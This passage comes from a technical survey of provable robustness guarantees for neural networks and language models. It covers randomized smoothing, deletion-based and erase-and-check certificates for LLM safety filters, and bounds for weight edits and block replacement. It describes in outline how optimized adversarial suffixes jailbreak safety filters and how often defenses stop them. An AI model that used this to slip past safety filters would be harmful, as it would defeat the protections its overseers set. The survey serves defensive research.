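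When the query varies, the true worst case is unknown, so these gaps compare each bound with the largest output that a search found. If the search missed a larger output, the gaps overstate how loose the bounds are. With a fixed query, Ataei could compare the bounds with the exact worst case. At a radius of 1%, the median gap was 2.2% for the conic certificate and 11.3% for CROWN. The same kind of search came very close to the exact worst case in all 2,880 of these cases, so the remaining gap came from the relaxation and not from a weak search.

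The certificate is most accurate for radii below about 0.4% of a token's length. At that radius, the upper limit on an attention weight can be about e (2.7) times its lower limit. At a radius of 1%, this ratio was between e and e⁸ (about 3,000) in 94% of the cases at positions 4, 8 and 12. On artificial heads, all the methods were loose when the ratio was in this range. On GPT-2, the median gap of the conic certificate at these three positions was 13.5%, and only 7% of the cases had a gap of 1% or less.

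Branch and bound on the score ranges, with up to 24 relaxations solved per head, reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0% on one of the sentences at position 4, with a radius of 1%.

A radius of 0.4% is far too small to cover replacing one word with another, because unrelated token vectors of equal length are typically about 350 times that far apart.

The certificate is also slow. These are the median solve times with a varying query on four processor threads:

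| Query position | Tokens read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 22 s |
| 8 | 9 | 115 s |
| 12 | 13 | 382 s |

At position 4, CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds and α-CROWN 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. At position 12, certifying all 144 heads for one sentence, one after another, would take about 15 hours at the median time.

Each additional token adds 193 rows and columns to the matrix X. With 1,024 tokens, X would have almost 198,000 rows, and one copy in double precision would take about 310 gigabytes. Ataei describes a smaller relaxation that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens and satisfies the same error bound, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

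All these certificates start from the normalized tokens that one head reads. To cover a change to the prompt, a proof would also have to bound how far that change moves those tokens after passing through the earlier blocks.

### Why bounding operations one at a time is loose

One way to carry a proof through a block is to use the block's linear approximation and bound the remainder:

F(x + δ) − F(x) − DF(x)δ,

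where DF(x) is the block's Jacobian at the original input. The remainder and its slope are both zero at δ = 0, so for small changes it is a second-order quantity. CROWN can bound it one operation at a time, but Ataei proves that this approach has an unavoidable cost.

Any straight line that stays above the curve x² for x between −ω and ω is at least ω² high at both ends, so it is also at least ω² high in the middle, where the curve is zero. In a layer with many squares, the original input lies in the middle of every range, so the errors all add up there. The final bound is therefore at least the sum of the squares' separate maxima, even if no single perturbation can make all the squares large at once.

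The variance inside layer normalization is an extreme case. Suppose a token has d numbers and its perturbation δ has Euclidean length at most ρ. The second-order part of the variance is

(1/d) · Σᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²,

where δ̄ is the average of the δᵢ. The sum of squares can't exceed ρ², so the true maximum is ρ²/d. A single square can be as large as (1 − 1/d)ρ², which requires putting nearly the whole perturbation into one number. Bounding the d squares separately allows for this in every number at once and gives (d − 1)ρ²/d. The bound is too large by a factor of d − 1, which is 767 for GPT-2 small.

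More generally, suppose the second-order part is a sum of squares, ½δᵀHδ. Its maximum over the ball is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H, while bounding each square separately gives at least ½ρ² times the sum of all the eigenvalues. The two agree only if all the squares depend on the component of δ along the same direction.

No choice of slopes can remove this excess within one layer, which limits what α-CROWN can gain by optimizing them. When Ataei varied the number of optimization steps from 20 to 500 in the single-head tests, the median ratio between α-CROWN's gap and the conic certificate's changed by less than 0.1%. The theorem covers remainders, not a head's full output, so it suggests a reason for CROWN's larger gaps on single heads but doesn't prove that this is the cause.

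Ataei tested the theorem on 132 remainders from GPT-2 small. In each test, the vector for one token entering a block could change by 0.05% to 0.2% of its length, and a head in the next block read the result. The predicted sum of separate maxima was 33 to 722 times the true second-order maximum, with a median of 140. A median factor of 11 arose because no single perturbation can make every operation large at once. A further factor of about 14 came from ignoring the cancellation between positive and negative terms and from treating the two quantities in each product as if they always moved together. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum.

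A method that bounded a block's nonlinear operations jointly could therefore tighten these bounds by about two orders of magnitude. The conic relaxation already bounds them jointly within a single attention head, and Ataei leaves extending it to whole blocks for future work.

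## Probabilistic guarantees from random noise and random deletion

The methods so far analyze the model's internals, where attention, normalization and depth loosen the bounds or increase the computation needed. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs. It takes a majority vote over the model's answers to randomly altered copies of the input. Because the designer chooses the random alterations, a proof about them alone can limit how fast the majority changes as the input changes. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to build the first certified ImageNet classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then proved the best possible radius for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

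### The certificate for Gaussian noise

Let f be any classifier, and let ε be noise that adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f gives most often on x + ε. Suppose f gives answer A with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Then g also returns A at x + δ for every δ with

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

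To prove this, fix δ and look for the worst classifier that still gives A with probability p around x. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two overlapping clouds. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

exp( (2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. To make A as rare as possible in the second cloud, the worst classifier gives A where this ratio is smallest, until those points hold a share p of the first cloud. They fill a half-space that ends at a flat boundary, a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ. Shifting the cloud by δ moves its centre toward that boundary, so the share of A falls to

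Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower the share from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst, and a change of length 1 can lower it to 0.63. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might be this half-space classifier.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which can even be discontinuous. A function that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.2 has no finite Lipschitz bound, but averaging it over noise with σ = 0.5 gives a function whose slope never exceeds 0.8. In general, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ. The radius of 1.16 is therefore again a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, 2.33/2, but this bound comes from the noise, not the weights. Depth, attention and parameter count matter only through their effect on p and on the computation each run takes, so the method works even on a model that the user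 can reach only through an API.

The difficulty moves to p, because the model has to recognize very noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs from ImageNet and chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

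At radius 1, this is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, but LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificates can't fail by chance.

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) chooses the noise level separately for each input and reports an advantage of 17.1% on ImageNet at radius 1. The proof above uses the same σ at x and x + δ, so a method that varies σ by input must also control how much σ changes between these points.

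### How sampling limits the radius

A program cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates p by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence limit for p, with a failure probability of 0.001. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the limit is about 0.989, which shortens the radius in the example by only about 0.02.

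The loss is much greater when the vote is unanimous. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite radius, but no finite sample can establish that. The chance of n unanimous votes is pⁿ, so values of p down to α^(1/n) still have a chance of at least α of producing them. The largest radius that n votes can certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001:

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit on p | Largest radius |
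|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Going from 100,000 to a million votes adds only about half of σ. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 votes already took 110 seconds.

### Changes to every pixel at once

Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball, which is a poor fit for attacks that change every pixel slightly. If all d numbers in an image change by the same amount, that amount can be at most the radius divided by √d, which is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. As with LipNeXt, a radius near 1 therefore allows each number to change by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

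Covering eight steps would require a radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Changing the shape of the noise would not help much, because Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise that certifies every possible classifier against changes of up to η in each of d numbers must have a standard deviation that grows like η√d on nearly every number.

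Higher resolution offsets some of this loss. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of 4, so a 224 × 224 photograph can tolerate about four times as much noise as the same photograph at 56 × 56. The Euclidean radius and √d then both grow by a factor of 4, so the allowed change per pixel stays the same. This works only if the extra pixels repeat information that the smaller image contains.

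### From noise to deletion

One can also add Gaussian noise to a language model's embeddings, but replacing a word changes its embedding by a very large amount. If the numbers in an embedding have typical size s, two unrelated embeddings of width 768 are about 39s apart. A guarantee based on 100,000 unanimous votes would cover that distance only if σ were about 10s, and noise ten times as large as the embeddings would hide most of the information in them. *Text-CRS* (2023) therefore uses different kinds of randomness for replaced, reordered, inserted and deleted words in BERT.

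Random deletion suits replaced words more naturally than random noise does. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced the method in 2020 for images, where it removes random pixels. For a text of N tokens, it keeps k random positions and deletes or hides the rest. The smoothed model returns the most common answer over all possible choices of k positions. The attacker replaces r of the N tokens.

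Choose the same positions in the original and the attacked text. If none of the r changed positions is among them, the two shortened texts are identical, and so are the model's answers. The probability of this is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from N. The vote share of any answer can therefore change by at most 1 − ρ. With two possible answers, the winner keeps its majority if

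p > 1/2 + (1 − ρ) = 3/2 − ρ.

With more than two possible answers, the winner's lead over the runner-up must exceed 2(1 − ρ), because an attack may move votes from the winner to the runner-up.

For 100 tokens with 10 kept and 3 changed,

ρ = (90 · 89 · 88) / (100 · 99 · 98) ≈ 0.727,

so the vote share must exceed about 0.773. Other numbers of changed tokens give:

| Changed tokens | Chance of missing them all | Vote share needed |
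|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.773 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.522 | 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.467 | 1.033 |

Seven changes cannot be certified, even with a unanimous vote. The limit comes from the requirement that ρ stay above 1/2, so more samples can't raise it. No better argument from the vote share can raise it either, because a model might answer correctly on every part of the original text but wrongly whenever its input contains a changed token. Its vote share would then fall from 1 to exactly ρ.

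The certificate can cover more changes in a longer text only if the model works with a smaller fraction of the tokens. Keeping 10% of a 1,000-token text limits the certificate to 6 changes. Keeping only 10 tokens would raise the limit to 66, but few questions can be answered from so little text.

The certificate doesn't restrict what the changed tokens become, so *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) lets any word replace any other. *SAFER*, by contrast, allows only listed synonyms.

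### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, the procedure from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, checks every allowed deletion instead of sampling. To cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by deleting the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the last 20. If an attacker added such a suffix to a harmful prompt, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the guarantee for suffixes has no sampling error.

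Other kinds of insertion need many more checks. For a 100-token prompt, covering one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes 1,811 checks, and covering 20 tokens scattered anywhere takes more than 5 × 10²⁰. More checks also make it more likely that a harmless prompt will be flagged by mistake.

Some suffixes make a request harmless. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by an instruction not to answer it. Erase-and-check has to flag this prompt, because one of the shortened versions it checks is the request alone.

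### Certifying a safety filter for about two tokens

Chen and colleagues certify safety filters that they built by instructing a language model to label each request safe or unsafe. They hide each token independently with probability β, or replace it with a random token. A second model then predicts the original text, and the filter labels that prediction.

Their proof finds the worst classifier in the same way as the Gaussian proof. Each noisy text has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the attacked prompt. The worst classifier flags texts in increasing order of the ratio of the second probability to the first, until the flagged texts' total probability under the original prompt equals the original vote share. Sorting by this ratio is an exact solution because the problem is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a fixed weight must be packed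 at the lowest value.

When the noise hides tokens, a noisy copy conceals all d changed tokens with probability βᵈ. If the filter flags a share p of the copies of the original prompt, it must flag at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the copies of the attacked one. With β = 0.1, a single changed token already reduces the guaranteed share to at most 0.1, so a majority vote could never have a certificate. Chen and colleagues instead let the smoothed filter raise an alarm when it flags at least 0.0046% of the copies. Two changed tokens then require p to be at least about 0.990, and three require 0.999.

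They tested 50 harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench, with a million noisy copies of each. These are the average numbers of replaced tokens that the certificates cover:

| Model used as the filter | Hidden tokens | Randomly replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

An average radius of 2.02 is small, but these requests are short, and changing a few words can remove the harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens could change before that happened. A much larger radius on such requests would force the filter to flag harmless text.

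For longer requests, the noise limits the certificate. With each request repeated five times, the estimate by hand rose to 14.60, but the certificate for Llama-3-8B with β = 0.25 and hidden tokens reached only 6.84. That certificate could not exceed 7, because 0.25⁸ is below the alarm threshold.

The very low threshold is the weakest part of this result. If the filter flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, then with 99% confidence it would flag less than 0.0046% of all such copies. But Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using benign prompts and didn't test it on separate ones, so they have no independent estimate of how often the smoothed filter would raise false alarms. Raising the threshold to 10% reduces the average radius to zero.

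They also certify an average of 6.41 replaced tokens for Llama-3-8B in a setting meant to represent suffix attacks. The first ten tokens of the prompt stay free of noise, which covers the rest of the prompt and a block of padding after it. The certificate allows replacements anywhere in this noisy region, but it does not cover a suffix of arbitrary text and length. The requests are short, so the ten protected tokens hold much of their meaning, which helps explain the larger radius. At β = 1, the radius is infinite because the filter receives no information from the noisy region.

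These defenses would look much stronger if judged by attacks alone. Chen and colleagues optimized 20-token suffixes with full access to each defended model. Almost all the defenses without randomness led to 0% refusals, and none exceeded 2%. With hidden or randomly replaced tokens, the models still refused 80% to 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the randomness, which makes it harder for the attack to find the effective suffixes that exist.

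### Larger radii that the deletion proof does not support

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts with many tokens hidden, to teach it to recognize harmful requests from fragments. The smoothed model's output is decided by a vote over its responses to random subsets of the user's tokens, with the system prompt and chat template left intact. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, is used to label the responses as refusals or not. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

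That figure can't be a valid certificate. Their theorem requires the winner's lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but their proof gives 2(1 − ρ), the condition derived above. If a sample keeps 70% of the tokens, it misses a single changed token with probability 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the proof doesn't certify even one change. Even the printed condition allows at most 7 changes, not 14.6, with 100,000 unanimous votes and their failure probability of 0.001.

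Cheng and colleagues also varied the share of tokens kept, and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most that the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

So a model with a valid certificate for several tokens would lose most of its usefulness on this test, where guessing is right 25% of the time. The defense may still work well in practice. With 70% of tokens kept, it reduced the success rate of one strong attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

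In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report smaller radii, but these also depend on steps that the deletion proof doesn't cover. They hide random words, fill the gaps with synonyms, and have ChatGPT-3.5 answer 1,000 such versions of each input. The average radii were 1.58 words for judging film reviews, 3.51 for sorting news by topic and 1.16 for maths word problems. An earlier method based on plain masking reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

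Their bound multiplies 1 − ρ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how reliably synonyms preserve meaning. The deletion argument proves the bound for γ = 1. A smaller value is valid only if it holds for every replacement an attacker could choose, including words picked because their synonyms mislead the model.

*CluCERT* also groups the altered texts by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. As a result, a small shift in the texts can cause a large change in the vote. Suppose 51% of the texts fall into a group where every answer is right and 49% into a group where every answer is wrong. If an attack moves 2% of all the texts from the first group to the second, the filtered vote changes from unanimously right to unanimously wrong. The bound on 1 − ρ doesn't rule this out because it limits changes only in the unfiltered vote.

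A language model also shortens each input to its most important words before the procedure starts, and the radius counts changes to the shortened text. One change to the original could alter which words remain, and so become several changes in the shortened text. For these reasons, the figures are better read as estimates of robustness than as certificates.

### Combining deletion with Gaussian noise

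The deletion proof assumes that any sample containing a changed token is lost, even if the new word is nearly the same as the old one. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) describes a method that keeps random subsets of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate depends on how many tokens changed and how far their embeddings moved.

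A calculation shows why this can help. If 10 of 100 tokens are kept and 3 of the 100 are changed, 27.3% of the samples contain a change. Suppose the changed embeddings together move by at most half of σ. Gaussian noise then limits the change in the vote within those samples to 19.7%, so the overall vote share falls by at most 5.4 percentage points instead of 27.3, and it would have to exceed 0.554 instead of 0.773. Replacing words with unrelated ones moves the embeddings much further, and the advantage mostly disappears.

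The method handles suffixes by adding dummy tokens to the prompt in advance. An attacker's suffix replaces these tokens, so the prompt's length stays fixed, and the certificate covers any suffix with as many tokens as the dummy text.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines discrete noise on text with continuous noise on images, and certifies safety filters against attackers who change both. Separate certificates for text and images would not be enough, because two changes that are each harmless alone might together flip the filter's answer.

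### A guarantee for a vote about labels

These certificates give no guarantee for answers that come from a single ordinary run of the model. Cohen and colleagues point out that even when the operator answers with the vote, an attacker can bring it close to a tie with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, and a program using a limited number of samples then often has to abstain.

The failure probability also applies to each input separately. Chen and colleagues certify each of their 50 prompts with 99% confidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 certificates is false could be as high as 40%.

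Two runs of a chatbot rarely produce the same paragraph, so voting also requires a rule that assigns each response a label. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues use such a rule to label responses as harmful or harmless, or as one of the commands a robot can carry out. The certificate then covers the label, even if the rule has labeled a harmful response harmless.

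Chen and colleagues describe three things one could certify about a chatbot. The most practical is a filter on the prompt, which is what they certify. Many attacks try to make the response begin with "sure", so one could also certify that it doesn't, but this wouldn't stop an attack with a different aim. The most general option is to certify a judgment of the whole response, either for safety or for the correctness of code or mathematics. They expect useful certificates of this kind to be difficult to obtain from the model's vote share alone.

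*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) avoids a judge by voting on each token. The model runs on several copies of the prompt, each with different noise added to its embeddings, and the most common next token is added to the response. To save time, the method can use the vote for only the first few tokens and generate the rest with a single run on the original prompt. This may still work well as a defense, because responses usually continue the way they began. But the last run adds no noise to the attacker's prompt, so a smoothing proof for the first tokens doesn't extend to the rest.

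### The cost of the votes

Certification takes far more computation than answering a prompt. Chen and colleagues used 50 million noisy prompts for each combination of filter and noise, and the experiments took about two weeks in total on eight H800 processors.

For images, using the smoothed model takes much less computation than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues made each ImageNet prediction from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy, although with so few copies the program abstained on 12% of the images. Chen and colleagues' safety filter can't reduce computation as much, because it has to distinguish a 0.0046% share of flagged copies from zero. At that share, 100,000 copies contain fewer than five flagged ones on average, so applying the certified rule to each new prompt would take on the order of 100,000 runs.

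### Denoisers and training under noise

A higher vote share increases the radius and reduces the number of samples needed for the certificate. Training the model on noisy inputs can raise the vote share. Cohen and colleagues did this with photographs, and Cheng and colleagues did it with partly hidden prompts. The proof still holds after this training because it applies to any f.

A denoiser avoids retraining the model by trying to restore each noisy copy before the model processes it. The proof still holds because it applies to any f, including the denoiser and model combined. For images, researchers first trained denoisers for this purpose and later used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For text, *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* uses the language model itself to fill in the hidden words.

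The radius depends heavily on the quality of the denoiser. In tests by Chen and colleagues with hidden tokens and Llama-3-8B as the filter, the average radius was 1.82 tokens with a text diffusion model as the denoiser and 2.76 with GPT-4o. Vicuna and Llama-3 followed the denoising instructions so poorly that the radius was zero.

A good denoiser can also restore a harmful meaning that a request has lost. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that 2.12 tokens could change before the request stopped being harmful, but the radius with GPT-4o is larger than that. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from its context even after the crucial words have changed. In one of their examples, the diffusion model made the opposite error and restored a request to "hack into" a corporate network as a request to "log into" it. This is safe for a chatbot, but a filter would miss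 the harmful request.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) presents a method that corrects the model's internal values instead of its input. Random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning can shift the average output of the model's components in a consistent direction, and the method subtracts this shift without retraining. More examples then qualify for a certificate, but the certificates cover only random variation in prompts, which is a weaker guarantee than robustness to changes chosen by an attacker.

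## Guarantees about changes made inside the model

Most of the certificates so far cover changes to a model's input. Researchers and developers also deliberately change a model's internals. They add a steering vector to the residual stream to push the model toward a topic or tone. They delete an activation (an internal value), or replace it with one from another prompt, to find out what it does. They also swap a block for a simpler one, edit weights to correct a mistake, and round weights to save memory (quantization).

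Each of these changes amounts to adding a vector inside the model. Replacing an activation a with a′ adds a′ − a, and deleting it adds −a. Replacing a block B with B̂ adds B̂(x) − B(x), where x is the block's input. Changing a weight matrix W to W + E adds Ex to the matrix's output, where x is the matrix's input, and this vector has length at most ‖E‖ · ‖x‖.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a vector v enters the last token's residual stream partway through the model, where the stream is h. Write R(h) for everything the later blocks add. The final vector then moves from h + R(h) to h + v + R(h + v). If we hold the final normalization scale fixed, the difference between two tokens' logits is linear in the final vector, so some vector u gives its change as

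u · v + u · (R(h + v) − R(h)).

The first term, the direct effect, is exactly linear in v and needs no bound. Holding the scale fixed is only a mild restriction for RMSNorm, which divides every logit by the same positive number. Changing the scale can therefore change the size of one token's lead over another, but not which token leads.

If v is added to an earlier token's residual stream instead, it has no direct effect on the next-token prediction. Residual connections carry v forward only at that token's position, so it can reach the last token only through attention.

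The second term is the indirect effect. If the later layers have Lipschitz bounds L₁, …, L_N, the composition rule for residual layers gives

‖R(h + v) − R(h)‖ ≤ ((1 + L₁) ⋯ (1 + L_N) − 1) · ‖v‖.

Halfway through GPT-2 small, 12 residual additions remain. If each has a bound of 1, the indirect effect is at most 4,095 times the largest direct effect that a vector of the same length could have.

A more precise approach uses the Jacobian of R at h:

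R(h + v) − R(h) = DR(h)v + remainder, with ‖remainder‖ ≤ ½M‖v‖².

Here M bounds how fast the Jacobian changes on the line from h to h + v. Calculating DR(h)v takes little compute, but bounding M is hard. With ReLU, no finite M exists because the slope jumps at zero.

Here is a small example. The stream has two numbers, the logit difference is the first number at the end, and it currently equals 1. The second number is 2, and one later layer adds 4 · tanh(second number) to the first. Let v = (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The direct effect lowers the lead to exactly 0.7. The layer has Lipschitz constant 4, and M is 3.08:

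| Method | Indirect effect | Lead after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Lipschitz bound | −2 to 2 | −1.3 to 2.7 |
| Derivative plus curvature | −0.27 to 0.50 | 0.43 to 1.20 |

Only the last method proves that the lead stays positive. Doubling v quadruples that method's curvature term and reduces its proven lower bound to −0.91, although the true lead would be 0.51.

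Running the changed model gives the exact effect of one known vector on one known prompt, so a bound is unnecessary there. Bounds are useful for sets of cases, such as every vector up to some length or one vector on every prompt.

### Rounded weights

Suppose quantization rounds each entry of a 768 × 768 matrix to the nearest multiple of s. Each error is at most s/2, so the spectral norm of the error matrix E is at most 384s. It reaches 384s if every error is as large as possible and all have the same sign. If the errors behaved like independent random numbers, the norm would be about 16s. Neither estimate is necessary after the rounding, because E is then known and a program can compute its norm. But this norm covers the error at only one matrix. Later layers can amplify that error, and each adds its own rounding errors.

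In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study transformers that read strings of bits. They prove that the whole model's output is Lipschitz in its weights if layer normalization has a positive stabilizer ε and the weights stay in a bounded region. The same constant works for every input of every length, and the bound covers weight changes from both rounding and editing.

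The paper gives no number for the constant, but another of its bounds suggests that such constants can be enormous. That bound limits the amplification from normalization to (1 + 1/√ε)ᴸ for L layers, which is about 10³⁰ for 12 layers and ε = 10⁻⁵. The paper's limit on the effect of flipping one input bit contains the square of this factor, divided by the length of the string. No single bit can therefore change the answer by a fixed margin if the string is long enough, which with these numbers means something like 10⁶⁰ bits.

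### BlockCert

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, replaces the blocks of a language model one at a time and proves how the errors combine. Suppose replacement i differs from the original block by at most εᵢ on every input, and both have Lipschitz bound Lᵢ. Then the output of the whole model moves by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j).

Andric checked this theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether a particular language model satisfies those assumptions.

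The theorem requires a limit on each error εᵢ that holds for every input. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, the errors are measurements on a few prompts, and the larger test set has only ten prompts and 251 tokens. The replacement blocks are exact copies of the original weights run by different code, so the measured errors come from numerical differences between the two implementations. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the method can certify a simpler block.

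The Lipschitz bounds are only partly proved. Andric used bound propagation to certify constants of about 1,100 to 1,900 for five of the MLPs, and these hold within a ball of radius 1. The attention constants come from the norms of the weight matrices and can hold only for tokens of limited size.

Combining the two gives a factor of between 160,000 and 600,000 for each of the five blocks. If the other blocks have similar factors, the theorem allows an error in the first block to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. The largest error Andric measured anywhere in the reassembled model was 2.13.

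In one experiment, scaling the output of the MLP in block 15 to a third made TinyLlama refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none, while it still answered the harmless ones. This edit moved the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23. If the second figure describes the stream before the final normalization, the later blocks must have added at least 38 of the 42, because the residual connections carry forward only the original 4.26. The change was amplified about 10 times on these prompts, while the Lipschitz bounds for the six later blocks would allow a factor of about 10³¹.

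### WARP

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit text classifiers to correct their mistakes on inputs that an attacker has altered. They tested BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, on two tasks. The method changes a single 768 × 768 matrix just before the final classification layer. It searches for a small change that gives every text under repair a margin of at least 1 and keeps a margin of at least 0.3 on texts the model already classifies correctly.

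The margin is not linear in the weights, so each step solves a linear approximation, and the procedure repeats until the real network reaches a margin of 1 on every text under repair. That guarantee is therefore exact, and all 310 texts met it. The second guarantee, a margin of at least 0.3 on 2,000 protected texts, relies on the approximation. Sixteen of those texts ended slightly below 0.3, though the model still classified them correctly.

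A third guarantee is a certified radius of m/(2L), where m is the margin and L is the product of the norms of the last two matrices. The proof omits the factor of √2 from the margin argument, but the radius is still valid because it divides by 2, which is larger than √2.

However, this radius surrounds the vector that enters the repaired layer, after all the attention blocks. A changed word passes through those blocks first, and L doesn't include them. The median radii were 0.211 and 0.305 for DistilBERT and 0.016 and 0.028 for BERT. Of 1,207 attacked film reviews given to the repaired DistilBERT, only 5 produced an inner vector within 20 radii of a repaired one. The repair still raised accuracy on these reviews from 22.3% to 69.0%, a measured improvement that the certificates don't explain. It lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 98.2% to 91.4%.

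Hsu and colleagues also tested how conservative the radii are by adding random perturbations of increasing size. The model's answer first changed at a median of 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT, and at 250 and 400 times for BERT. They attribute this gap to the Lipschitz bound, but much of it may come from using random perturbations. In 768 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with the most damaging direction. If the margin were linear nearby, a perturbation in the most damaging direction would change the answer at about 3 times the certified radius for DistilBERT, and at about 30 and 47 times for BERT.

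### FragileFlow

In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study random changes to the weights of models they fine-tune on multiple-choice questions. They want to limit the error rate for whichever correct option the model misses most often. Their main theorem bounds a related risk, averaged over copies of the model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the trained weights. To extend this result to the single model that people use, they assume the noise rarely changes any option's score by more than γ/2, where γ is a chosen safety margin.

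They describe two ways to justify the assumption. Noise in d weights has a length of about σ√d. If L is a Lipschitz bound for the scores as functions of the weights, it is therefore enough that

L · σ · √d ≤ γ/2,

apart from a small correction. This is a valid proof but a demanding one. For a model with 124 million trained weights, L = 1 and γ = 1, σ can be at most about 0.000045. If L is a million, it can be at most 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

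The alternative replaces L with G, the largest gradient norm of any score at the trained weights. This simpler condition omits the second-order term in the exact inequality, ½H‖noise‖², where H bounds the curvature. With G = 1 and noise of length 0.5, the omitted term is as large as the remaining one once H reaches 4. A proof using the gradient condition therefore also needs a bound on H over the whole neighbourhood.

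Li and colleagues don't claim that either condition holds automatically. During training, they penalize changes in the scores under noise, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Making the noise σ small enough to satisfy the assumption weakens the main theorem, because the theorem includes a penalty that grows as the noise shrinks. The penalty measures how far the noisy weights are from a distribution fixed before training. Suppose a million weights move by a total distance of 1 during training, with L = 1 and γ = 1. Even if that distribution is the best possible Gaussian, the penalty is about 800,000. With four answer options, the theorem would then give no guarantee without more than 25 million examples of the rarest option, but such tests usually have thousands of questions.

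### Proofs built on an explanation of the model

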